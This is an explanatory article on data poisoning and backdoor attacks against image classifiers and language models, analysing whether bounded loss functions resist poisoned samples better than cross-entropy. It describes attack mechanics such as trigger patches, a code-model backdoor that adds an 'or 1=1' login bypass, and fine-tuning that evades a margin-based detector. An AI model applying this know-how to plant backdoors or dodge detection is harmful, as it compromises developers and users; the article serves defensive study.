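# Cross-entropy loss and poisoned training data: whether bounded losses prevent overconfident fitting

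## What is a poisoned sample, and how is a classifier trained on one?

A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered so that the trained model does something its owner didn't intend. This kind of attack is called data poisoning. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces it to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models have since proved vulnerable too.

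Most image classifiers and language models learn by minimising cross-entropy loss. A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction is from the answer given in the training data, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Cross-entropy loss grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to that answer approaches zero. Some researchers hold that this is why models fit an attacker's samples so readily, and that a loss which limits the influence of any one sample would prevent it.

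### Noise, sabotage and backdoors

Wrong labels can get into training data without an attacker, such as when annotators make mistakes or a web scraper pairs a picture with the wrong caption. These errors follow no pattern that would carry over to new inputs, but models fit them anyway. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which deep networks reached zero training error on completely random labels, though they then failed on test data. Weight decay and dropout, two standard methods for limiting overfitting, did little to prevent the overfitting. Any theory of why networks fit poisoned samples in particular must therefore account for the fact that they can also fit wrong labels without an attacker or a trigger.

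NIST calls an attack meant to degrade a model's overall performance availability poisoning. Its crudest form is label flipping, in which the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels. Label flipping may require poisoning a large percentage of the data, and the damage is easy to see because accuracy falls for everyone. Targeted poisoning aims to change the model's answers on only a handful of chosen inputs.

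A backdoor is harder to notice. It is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. NIST credits the first such attack to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They trained a detector of US traffic signs on data that included falsely labeled signs with a patch the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the trigger, the network's average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean data, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

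Now suppose a training set of 50,000 photographs in ten classes, 5,000 to a class. An attacker takes 2,500 of them, 5% of the whole, from the nine classes other than "dog", pastes a small patch in the corner of each and changes its label to "dog". The set then has 7,500 images with the label "dog", and a third of them show a horse, a ship or a frog with a patch in the corner. After training, a clean photograph of a horse still comes out as "horse". Add the patch, and it comes out as "dog". (The horse and the dog come from an illustration by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*.)

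This is dirty-label poisoning, in which the labels are visibly wrong for the images. A model trained on clean data can also help detect the mismatch. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and used it to compute the loss of every image in a set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. They found about 20 of the poisoned images among the 300 or so with the highest loss, whereas a random selection of that size would contain fewer than one on average.

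In clean-label poisoning, every label looks correct. The attacker may put the patch only on real dogs, which in the ten-class set would mean half of all the dogs if the share of poisoned images stayed at 5%. When Turner and colleagues tried this without otherwise altering the images, only one class exceeded a 50% success rate, even at 25% poisoning. They explained that a model can recognise a dog by its looks, so it doesn't need to rely much on the patch. The attack worked when they first made the dogs hard to recognise, either by adding small pixel changes chosen to raise another model's loss or by using an image generator to shift the picture slightly towards another class. Even so, *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks in general need more poisoned samples and succeed less often. They matter because many attackers can't control the labels. Someone who submits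 a file to a malware database, for instance, does not choose the label that antivirus software gives it.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without some assumption about the data or the attack, a backdoor trigger can't be distinguished from any other feature, so a filter can't be relied on to catch poisoned samples as outliers. They created a backdoor by pasting hats onto pictures of cats and leaving the labels unchanged, although similar pictures might have been in the data anyway. Even without poisoning, a tennis ball in an image pushes an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards the label "tennis ball". This matters for defences that only change the loss, because the loss is computed from the model's probabilities and the given label. It therefore treats a poisoned image of a horse and a correctly labelled but confusing photograph of a dog in the same way whenever those probabilities match.

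### What the attacker and the defender control

Changing the loss is a defence only if the defender does the training. Gu and colleagues assumed instead that the user hands training to an outsider, who can freely alter the data, the settings or the finished parameters. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) call this the outsourced-training threat model and distinguish it from the data-poisoning threat model, in which the attacker can modify only the training data.

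The argument for bounded losses applies to data poisoning. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes this setting for models that write and repair program code. The attacker supplies a poisoned dataset, directly or over the internet, but cannot change the architecture, the training procedure or the way the model runs afterwards. The defender, who trains the model, can change all of these and clean the data, but does not know that anyone has tampered with it.

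### Logits, softmax and one step of training

A classifier turns an image into ten scores, one per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z₁₀, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀))

Cross-entropy then uses only one of the ten, the probability of the label written in the training data. Call this the label probability, p, whether or not the label is right. The loss of the image is

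L = −log p

with the natural logarithm. An untrained network that gives every class the same probability has p = 0.1 and a loss of 2.3 on every image, clean or poisoned.

The difference appears once the network has learned what horses look like. For example, it might give a patched horse image a logit of 5 for "horse" and 0 for each of the other nine classes. Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 0.943 for "horse" and 0.006 for each of the others. The loss is then 5.06 with the attacker's label, "dog", whereas it would be 0.06 with the original label, "horse".

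Training reduces the loss by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, written θ) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the training program moves the parameters a small distance the other way:

new θ = old θ − η × (gradient of L with respect to θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice the program averages the gradients of a batch of images before each step. For the patched horse, the step raises the logit of "dog" and lowers that of "horse". If one could adjust the logits directly, with η = 1, the "dog" logit would go from 0 to 0.99 and the "horse" logit from 5 to 4.06. The label probability would rise from 0.006 to 0.04, and the loss would drop to 3.2.

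No one can adjust the logits of a single image directly, because they are computed from parameters that all images share. This sharing makes a backdoor possible. If the attacker drew evenly on the nine other classes, fewer than 300 patched horses train the network to associate horse shapes with "dog", while some 4,700 clean horses train it to associate them with "horse". All 2,500 images with the patch are labeled "dog", so no examples counter that association. Over many steps, the updates for shape largely cancel and the updates for the patch add up. Gu and colleagues saw the result in a network for handwritten digits, where some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

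A language model does the same thing at every token, which is a word or a piece of one. The classes are the entries of its vocabulary, the label is the token that comes next in the training text, and the loss of a text with T tokens is the average of T terms of the form −log p. A poisoned text is therefore a series of labelled examples, not all of which are unusual. In one attack that Yang and colleagues study, the trigger is the meaningless word "bb" in the description of a programming task, and the poisoned answer is a database query with the condition "or 1=1" added, so that anyone can log in without a valid password. Nearly every token of that answer also appears in the correct answer, and only the few that the attacker added are improbable.

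A tiny amount of poison can be enough to create a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that broke off into a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. One hundred such documents did not produce a backdoor. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, even though the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

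### Why a defence needs two numbers

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Turner and colleagues compute it only over inputs that do not already belong to the target class. If the target is "dog" and there are ten classes with 1,000 test images each, this means putting the patch on the 9,000 images that are not dogs and counting how many the model labels "dog". If the dogs were included, an unpoisoned classifier with perfect accuracy would score 10%, because it would correctly label the 1,000 dogs. For generated code, Yang and colleagues count the outputs that contain the malicious fragment.

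Clean accuracy is ordinary accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. A successful backdoor barely changes it, so routine testing misses the attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a clean accuracy of 81.2% for the best of 50 models with a BadNets backdoor and 81.4% for the best model without one. When the trigger was added to the images, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 10.1%, no better than guessing.

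A classifier can do well on either ASR or clean accuracy while doing badly on the other. One that answers "horse" to everything has an ASR of zero but a clean accuracy of 10%. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with a real defence called moderate-fitting, which changes the learning rate. They tested it on CodeBERT, a small code model that they had fine-tuned on poisoned programming tasks. In one setting it lowered the ASR from 18% to zero, but also lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference solution, from 55.8 to 33.7. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that runs 16 defences against 12 attacks at poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%, therefore reports both ASR and clean accuracy. It also reports accuracy on triggered images, because a model that no longer classifies a patched horse as "dog" may still classify it as "deer". Souly and colleagues also test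 whether phrases that resemble the trigger set off the backdoor.

### The claim about cross-entropy

Yang and colleagues observed that their code models' performance on clean data was roughly flat from early in training, while the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low at first and then climbed. They attribute the climb to cross-entropy loss. Because the loss is unbounded, they argue, it makes a model concentrate more and more on poisoned samples until the model overfits the trigger. They claim that bounding the gradient stops this.

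Part of this is older and fairly uncontroversial. Turner and colleagues made their dog images hard to recognise because gradient descent gives more weight to inputs on which the model does badly. They say this of typical losses, giving cross-entropy as an example, and attach no importance to its being unbounded.

The word "overfits" also covers two things that need separate explanations. A model may fit a poisoned sample, so that p climbs from 0.006 to above one half and "dog" becomes the predicted label. It may then become overconfident on the sample, with p at 0.999 and still rising. A backdoor can work without this overconfidence. The gibberish attack of Souly and colleagues trains a model to spread its probability over the whole vocabulary after the trigger, so a model that has learned the attack well gives no token a high probability. Cross-entropy is unbounded only as p approaches 0.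 As p approaches 1, the loss approaches 0, so the lack of an upper bound cannot, on its own, explain why confidence keeps growing there.

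## What exactly is unbounded in cross-entropy?

Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, but gradient descent updates the parameters using the derivatives of the loss. Whether a derivative is bounded depends on which variable it is taken with respect to.

### The loss and its derivatives

The derivative of −log p with respect to the label probability p is −1/p. Its magnitude is also unbounded, and at p = 0.0001 it is 10,000.

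No training step can change p directly, however. One also has to know how p responds when the label's logit, z, moves. Write p = exp(z)/S, where S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. By the quotient rule,

∂p/∂z = exp(z)/S − (exp(z)/S)² = p(1 − p)

When p is tiny, this is tiny too. A label that the model finds very improbable hardly gains any probability when its logit rises a little. The chain rule then multiplies the two derivatives:

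∂L/∂z = −(1/p) × p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)

The size of this derivative, 1 − p, is the label-logit gradient, and it cannot exceed 1. For the patched horse labeled "dog", the two factors are 157 and 0.0063, and their product is 0.994. The "dog" logit rose by this amount in the one-step example above.

| Label probability p | Loss, −log p | Size of the derivative with respect to p, 1/p | Label-logit gradient, 1 − p |
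|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 10,000 | 0.9999 |

Between the last two rows, the loss doubles and its derivative with respect to p grows a hundredfold, while its gradient with respect to the label's logit grows by 1%.

Cross-entropy loss can grow without limit even though its slope with respect to the label's logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The loss can be written as L = log S − z, where z is the label's logit and S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. When z is far below the highest logit, log S is close to that highest logit, so the loss is roughly the gap between the highest logit and z. Each extra unit of gap adds about one unit of loss, which makes the loss almost a straight line when plotted against z in this range.

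The gradient with respect to the logits remains bounded when the other logits are included. The derivative of the loss with respect to each of them is that class's probability, and these probabilities sum to 1 − p. The absolute sizes of all the components therefore total 2(1 − p), which *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2019) uses to measure how much weight a loss gives an example. The ordinary length of the gradient vector is greatest when a single wrong class holds all the remaining probability. It then equals √2 × (1 − p), so it never exceeds √2. For the patched horse, the length is 1.37.

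### The argument from 1/p

Yang and colleagues write the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the parameters as

−(y/p) ∇θ

where y is 1 for the token in the training data and 0 for every other token, and ∇θ is a term that backpropagation supplies. On clean data, they argue, a token with y = 0 and p near 0 causes no trouble. An attacker who changes y to 1 while p stays near 0 makes the gradient "exceedingly large", and so gives the poisoned sample an amplified weight. The journal version, which Yang and colleagues published in January 2026, keeps both the formula and the explanation.

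The formula is correct if ∇θ stands for the derivative of p with respect to the parameters. But that derivative also depends on p. Written out through the logits, it is

∂p/∂θ = p × [(1 − p) ∂z/∂θ − Σ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂θ]

where the sum runs over all the classes other than the label. The factor p outside the bracket cancels the 1/p exactly. What remains contains no division by a small number, so a mislabelled sample does not get an exploding gradient at the logits, however improbable its label.

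Clean and poisoned texts both have exactly one token with y = 1 at every position, so the contrast between y = 0 and y = 1 doesn't separate them either. A correct but unusual variable name can have as small a p as the attacker's token.

Before the argument was used against backdoors, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) applied it to wrong labels in general in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. They compared cross-entropy with mean absolute error, which for a softmax classifier equals 2 − 2p and so cannot exceed 2. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the parameters contains 1/p and that of mean absolute error does not, so they concluded that mean absolute error treats every sample equally. Wang and colleagues extended the calculation to the logits and found that it does not. The label-logit gradient of mean absolute error is 2p(1 − p), so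 samples with p near one half get the most weight and samples with p near 0 or 1 get almost none. They state that a high loss does not usually mean a high gradient.

The original comparison is partly right, because cross-entropy weights a sample 1/p times as heavily as mean absolute error, ignoring the constant 2. But this weight is relative, and it grows as p falls because the gradient of mean absolute error shrinks.

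The same 1/p also appears in work on supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model further on example answers. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the fine-tuning gradient as an average over answers that the model itself generates, as in reinforcement learning. If the model generates the reference answer with probability 0.001, that answer appears about once in a thousand samples, so it needs a weight of 1,000 to keep the gradient the same. Wu and colleagues attribute excessively large gradients to this weight. But the probability and the weight multiply to 1, so the weight doesn't enlarge the average gradient. Estimating the gradient by sampling answers would give erratic results, because most samples would contribute nothing and a few would contribute a huge value. Ordinary fine-tuning avoids this sampling problem because it takes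 the reference answer directly from the dataset.

The difference is clearer with longer answers. Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 in a program of 58 tokens, which is about the average length in one of the datasets that Yang and colleagues use. The probability of the whole program is then 0.9⁵⁸, or 0.0022, so the weight 1/p is about 450. The 58 label-logit gradients are 0.1 each and add up to 5.8, before the loss averages over the tokens. *GFT* (2026), a later fine-tuning method, still treats 1/p as an "explosive term" that needs suppressing.

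### A pull that does not fade

A sounder objection to cross-entropy is that it keeps training the model towards a label however implausible the label is. As the model's probability for the label falls towards zero, the size of the gradient on the label's logit approaches its maximum of 1. With a bounded loss, that gradient can fall to zero.

This distinction is long established in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. Suppose four people measure a table at 99, 100, 100 and 101 cm, and a fifth types 1,000 by mistake. The estimate with the least squared error is the mean, 280 cm. Peter Huber's loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so an observation's influence grows with its error at first and then levels off. With the switch at 2 cm, the estimate is 100.5, and it would be the same if the fifth person had typed 10,000. With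 a redescending estimator, the influence of a far-off observation returns to zero, for example because the loss is completely flat beyond a few centimetres, and the estimate is 100. If a sixth person makes the same typing error, Huber's estimate rises to 101 and the redescending one stays at 100. Poisoned samples resemble these repeated typing errors because they all err in the same direction.

Cross-entropy behaves like Huber's loss at the logits. The loss 1 − p, which is mean absolute error without the factor of 2, behaves like a redescending loss. Its label-logit gradient is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p does. Absolute error in the table example has an influence that never fades, because the error there is a distance in centimetres and not a probability. Zhang and Sabuncu use a truncated loss that is constant, and so has exactly zero gradient, whenever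 p is below a threshold, which they set at 0.5 in their experiments.

The label-logit gradient of a bounded loss has to fade in this way. If the label's logit keeps falling while the other logits stay fixed, the loss rises by the accumulated size of that gradient. If the gradient never dropped below some fixed size, the loss would eventually exceed any bound. The bound can also come from outside the loss function. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) keeps cross-entropy but limits the length of the logit vector. With a limit of 5, no two logits can differ by more than about 7.1, and the loss on ten classes cannot exceed 9.3. Once the raw logit vector reaches the limit, scaling it up further does not change the loss, so the gradient with respect to the raw logits shrinks. Deceptive cross-entropy, the loss that Yang and colleagues propose, caps the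 derivative with respect to p. The label-logit gradient is that derivative times p(1 − p), so it goes to zero as p does.

How much the fading matters depends on what the other samples contribute. Return to the set of 50,000 photographs with 2,500 patched images labelled "dog", and suppose that the model has learned the ten classes but still ignores the patch. It then gives a patched horse the same probabilities as a clean one. Adding up the label-logit gradients of all 50,000 images, without regard to their direction, gives the share that comes from the poisoned ones:

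| Stage of training | p of a clean image | p of a poisoned image | Poisoned share under cross-entropy | Poisoned share under the loss 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Logits of 5 and 0, as in the earlier example | 0.943 | 0.006 | 48% | 0.6% |
| Confident on clean images | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 98% | 0.6% |

Yang and colleagues argue that cross-entropy makes a model concentrate increasingly on poisoned samples, and under these assumptions it does. But from the second row to the third, the label-logit gradient of a poisoned image hardly changes, from 0.994 to 0.9999, while that of a clean image falls from 0.057 to 0.001. The poisoned images' share of the gradient rises because the clean images' gradients shrink. This would fit the late rise in attack success that Yang and colleagues observed, and it does not require an exploding gradient. In a real model, the share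 would fall again from 98% as the model learned the patch.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) expresses the same contrast as a target, which is the model's current probabilities minus the logit gradient. Under cross-entropy, the target for the label is always 1. When the loss weights each sample by p, the target is 2p − p². For the patched horse, this moves "dog" from 0.006 towards only 0.013, so the sample has little effect on the model.

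Fine-tuning experiments support the view that these improbable labels matter, though no attacker had poisoned the data. To prevent the supposed explosion, Wu and colleagues multiply each token's loss by the token's probability, which they treat as a constant when differentiating. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 21.3% before fine-tuning, 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.2% with their method. The gain is real, but their explanation for it is wrong. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, point out that the method is essentially the loss −p, which has the same gradient as 1 − p. They give a general formula: for any loss f(p) that falls as p rises, the label-logit gradient is −f′(p) p(1 − p). They then trained the same model with ordinary cross-entropy but dropped every token with p below 0.2, and the average rose from 22.7% to 38.2%,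 slightly above the 36.5% they got from −p. Because they still used ordinary cross-entropy on the remaining tokens, the harm must have come from the dropped ones, whose label-logit gradients lay between 0.8 and 1.

Li and colleagues also found the opposite on puzzles in a format the model had hardly seen before, where cross-entropy did better than −p. The average label probability was about 0.01. At that probability, the label-logit gradient has magnitude 0.99 for cross-entropy and 0.0099 for −p, so a loss like −p removes most of the training signal from correct labels as well as wrong ones.

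The pull may not need to vanish completely, as long as it is weak beside the pull of other samples. Wang and colleagues provide evidence for this with a loss that is unbounded but still resists wrong labels. Their improved version of mean absolute error sets the weight of each sample directly, at exp(8p(1 − p)), which is 7.4 when p is one half and falls to 1, not to zero, as p approaches 0. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs after giving 40% of them wrong labels. The network reproduced 75.0% of the wrong labels with cross-entropy but only 6.5% with the improved loss, and test accuracy rose from 63.3% to 81.5%.

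That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bounded loss protects a model. The usual theoretical support for this idea comes from Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. They proved that a loss tolerates uniformly random label errors, provided the errors are not too frequent, if its values over all possible labels always add up to the same constant, as those of mean absolute error do. They also attribute mean squared error's greater robustness over cross-entropy to its boundedness. But the theorem concerns the classifier with the lowest possible average loss and does not establish which samples most influence training before that classifier is reached. It also assumes random errors, which excludes a patch that always comes with the label "dog". Ghosh and colleagues also warn that training with mean absolute error is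 slow because its gradient can quickly saturate.

### Where large parameter gradients come from

None of this means that a poisoned sample can't have a large gradient with respect to the parameters. It can, but the size comes from elsewhere in the network. In the final layer, each class k has a vector of weights wₖ, and its logit is the product wₖ · f, where f is the feature vector, the list of activations that the earlier layers compute from the image. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to those weights is

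∂L/∂wₖ = (pₖ − yₖ) f

where yₖ is 1 for the label and 0 otherwise. The first factor is the error at the logit, which the loss controls and which never exceeds 1 in size. The second has no such limit. Taken over all ten classes, the length of this gradient is the length of the logit gradient times the length of f. If the patched horse has a feature vector of length 10, the result is 13.7, and if the patch makes the features three times as long, it is 41.

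Changing the loss does not remove this factor. The loss 1 − p multiplies each gradient by p, so the two figures become 0.087 and 0.26, and the longer feature vector still produces a gradient three times as large. Large activations can therefore offset part of the reduction from a bounded loss. Offsetting all of it at p = 0.006 would take features 157 times as long, which a patch is unlikely to produce, but at p = 0.5 it would take features only twice as long.

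As activations grow, the effect on the model's predictions grows faster than the gradient does. One step of length η adds η(1 − p) f to the weights for "dog", which raises the "dog" logit of the same image by η(1 − p) times the squared length of f. For another image with features f′, the logit rises by η(1 − p) f · f′, so the effect depends on how strongly the two images activate the same neurons. Suppose a patched horse and a patched ship share only one active neuron, the one that responds to the patch. Raising its activation from 2 to 6 in both images raises f · f′ from 4 to 36. Whatever the loss, what the model learns from one poisoned image therefore transfers quickly to others when the trigger produces strong activations.

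A model can learn a trigger even when the loss greatly reduces the influence of the poisoned images. The gradient for the weight that links neuron i to class k is (pₖ − yₖ) fᵢ. If the neuron outputs zero on every clean image, like the trigger-specific neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign network, the 47,500 clean images contribute nothing to that weight's gradient. A bounded loss makes the poisoned images' contributions small, but no clean image opposes them.

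In the layers before the last, backpropagation multiplies the logit error by each layer's weights and slopes, so the gradient can grow or shrink along the way. Reducing a sample's gradient at the logits by some fraction therefore may not reduce its share of the total parameter gradient by the same fraction. *SoFT* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that scales the initial label-logit gradients down to a chosen fraction. It cautions that this ratio holds for the logits at the start of training, but can change during training for the full parameter gradients.

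## Why do models become so confident on the poisoned samples they fit?

A backdoor works once the model gives a patched horse a higher logit for "dog" than for any of the other nine classes. Widening the gap further changes the model's confidence but not its prediction, yet training with cross-entropy widens it anyway. The gradient on the label's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the label. It shrinks as p rises but reaches zero only at p = 1, which softmax gives only if the label's logit is infinitely far above the others.

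The margin, which is the label's logit minus the highest other logit, is a convenient measure of this gap. Two probabilities close to 1 can have very different margins. If the other nine classes have equal logits, the margin is 6.8 at p = 0.99 and 11.4 at p = 0.9999.

### How fast the margin grows

Take a linear model with two classes and one weight vector w. For a sample with features x, the margin is m = w · x (with the sign of x chosen so that a positive margin means the model agrees with the label). The label probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so 1 − p = 1/(1 + eᵐ). As with the final-layer weights earlier, one step of gradient descent raises the margin by η(1 − p) times the squared length of x. Write a for η times that squared length. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, then

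dm/dt = a / (1 + eᵐ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + eᵐ and integrating gives

m + eᵐ = at + constant

For large t the exponential dominates the left side, so m is close to log(at). With a = 1 and a starting margin of 0, the margin is 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000. Every tenfold increase in training steps adds about 2.3 to the margin, which keeps growing as long as training continues.

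Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the corresponding result for a whole dataset. They assume that the data are linearly separable, which means that some weight vector w* classifies every training sample correctly. No finite weight vector can then minimise the loss. At any finite w, each sample still pulls the weights some distance in the direction of w*, and pulls that all have a component in the same direction can't cancel. The weights therefore grow forever, and so does the margin of every sample. After t steps the weights are

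w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every sample a margin of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The loss meanwhile falls like 1/t.

The vector ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given length of w. Training converges to this direction because the gradient of a well-fitted sample with margin m is about e⁻ᵐ, so the samples with the smallest margins soon supply nearly all of the gradient. Convergence is slow, with the error shrinking like 1/log t after t steps. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear models with exponential loss, larger steps that compensate for the vanishing gradient can make the error shrink like log t/√t instead.

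The theorem holds whether or not the labels are right. If a model can fit all of its poisoned samples along with the clean ones, the dataset is separable and every margin grows. The theorem covers linear models, with extensions to several classes and to one layer of a deep network under restrictive conditions, so it is only a guide to how a full image classifier behaves. Real training also stops after a finite number of steps, and weight decay, which penalises long weight vectors, gives the loss a finite minimum.

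Soudry and colleagues offer this growth as a reason why test accuracy can keep improving long after training error reaches zero, not as a defect. Cross-entropy also produces high confidence on fitted clean samples, so something else has to explain why backdoors stand out.

### Why a trigger must outvote the true class

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) explain this confidence in *MM-BD*. Suppose the model puts the "horse" logit 5 above the "dog" logit on a clean photograph of a horse. The attacker pastes the patch on that photograph and labels it "dog". For the model to fit this sample with a margin of 5 as well, the patch must shift the difference between the two logits by 10, with the first 5 cancelling the evidence for "horse" and the other 5 putting "dog" ahead.

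In a linear model where the trigger v is added to the image x, the two requirements are

(w_horse − w_dog) · x ≥ τ

(w_dog − w_horse) · (x + v) ≥ τ

and adding them gives (w_dog − w_horse) · v ≥ 2τ. Combined with the growth of margins, this means that the trigger's strength has to rise twice as fast as the margin of the samples. When every training image has a margin of 6.9, the patch is worth at least 13.8.

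The poisoned image itself may still have an ordinary margin of 5, because the horse in it offsets part of the patch's effect. The excess appears when the patch is on an image without a horse. On a blank background that favours neither class, the margin for "dog" over "horse" is 10. On a photograph of a real dog that already favours "dog" by 5, the margin is 15.

The argument sets a minimum for the trigger's strength, and only for a linear model. It doesn't limit how strong a clean class's features can become. *MM-BD* adds a reason why they usually stay weaker. Pictures of birds, for example, vary in species, pose and lighting, so no single feature appears in all of them. The trigger is the same each time, so a network can draw all of its evidence from that one pattern.

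### Measured margins

The detector in *MM-BD* looks for this excess. For each class, it starts from 30 images of random noise and changes the pixels by gradient ascent to maximize that class's margin. It keeps the largest margin found for each class and tests whether the highest of these is an outlier. The search needs no training data, clean photographs, or assumptions about the trigger's shape.

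Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained 30 CIFAR-10 classifiers for each of ten attack settings. When the attacker used a small BadNets-style patch and images from all nine other classes, the detector flagged all 30 classifiers and identified the correct target class. Its success rate ranged from 77% to 100% across the ten settings, and it wrongly flagged 4 of 30 clean classifiers. Severe class imbalance in clean data can also cause a false alarm, so an abnormal margin doesn't prove an attack. But imbalance doesn't explain the results for backdoored classifiers, because the target class still stood out (p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷) when the poisoned set had exactly 4,000 images in each class.

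Part of the excess confidence comes from lower logits for the other classes. The researchers took a classifier with a backdoor to "deer" and searched for an image that maximised only the "deer" logit. The other classes' logits fell well below those in a clean classifier, although the search did not optimise for this. A trigger in a deep network therefore seems to suppress evidence for the true class as well as add evidence for the target.

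The abnormality is also detected more often when the attack succeeds more often. In a clean-label attack, a poisoning rate of 0.4% produced an attack success rate of 11%, and the detector flagged one of ten classifiers. At a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack success rate was 94% and the detector flagged all ten. This fits the outvoting argument, because we wouldn't expect a patch that is too weak to override a horse's features at test time to produce an unusual margin.

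The difference is much smaller on the poisoned training images. In *Confidence Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) raised the poisoning rate of a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and compared poisoned images with clean images carrying the target label. At an attack success rate of 85%, average confidence was 0.95 on the poisoned images and 0.92 on the clean ones. An average probability doesn't convert exactly into an average margin, but the log-odds of these two figures are 2.9 and 2.4, half a logit apart. The extreme margins in *MM-BD* come from a search over all possible images, including ones where nothing opposes the trigger.

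Two further experiments show that a backdoor can survive when the target class's maximum margin is reduced. In one, an attacker who controls training fine-tunes the model to lower that margin and raise those of the other classes. After one epoch, the detector no longer flagged the model (p = 0.34), while the trigger still worked on 96% of test images and clean accuracy was 89%. In the other, Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained five classifiers with a privacy method that clips each sample's gradient and adds noise. The margins of all classes shrank substantially and clean accuracy fell to 58%, but the attack success rate was still 88%. The detector flagged all five classifiers because the target class's margin still stood out from the others.

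### Bounded losses leave this growth in place

Bounding the loss affects samples where p, the probability the model gives the training label, is small. But confidence grows on samples where p is large, and there the common bounded losses behave almost exactly like cross-entropy. The label-logit gradient has size 1 − p for cross-entropy and p(1 − p) for the loss 1 − p, which is the rescaled mean absolute error. For generalized cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed as a compromise between the two, it is pᵠ(1 − p), with q between 0 and 1. At p = 0.99, cross-entropy gives 0.0100 and the other two give about 0.0099. All three gradients contain the factor 1 − p, and none reaches zero before p reaches 1.

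The effect over time follows from the two-class model above. Under the loss 1 − p, the margin obeys dm/dt = ap(1 − p), which integrates to

eᵐ − e⁻ᵐ + 2m = at + constant

Again the term eᵐ eventually dominates, and the margin is again close to log(at). Suppose that the patched horse starts at a margin of −5, as in the earlier example. With a = 1 and no other samples to interfere, its margin changes as follows:

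| Steps | Margin under cross-entropy | Margin under the loss 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| 100 | 4.5 | −3.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Cross-entropy brings the sample to the decision boundary in 6 steps, and the bounded loss takes 158. Once the sample has crossed the boundary under both losses, the difference almost disappears. Generalized cross-entropy lies between the two columns at every step because its gradient is always between those of the other two losses.

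In a real model, the long delay can matter a great deal because other samples may meanwhile push the parameters to a point from which the model never fits the poisoned sample. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues requires a gradient that does not vanish on badly misclassified samples. It therefore does not cover mean absolute error or generalized cross-entropy, and there is no guarantee that a model trained with either loss will eventually fit every sample it could. A bounded loss may therefore keep a model from fitting a poisoned sample at all, but it has no special mechanism for limiting confidence on one the model has already fitted.

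Late in training, a model's behavior depends on the tail of the loss, which is how the loss approaches its minimum as the margin grows. Nacson and colleagues found that gradient descent on linear networks converges to the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the margin, but that this fails for heavier tails. Cross-entropy and the loss 1 − p both have exponential tails, and the bound on 1 − p applies at the other end of the curve, where the margin is very negative.

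### Capping confidence during training

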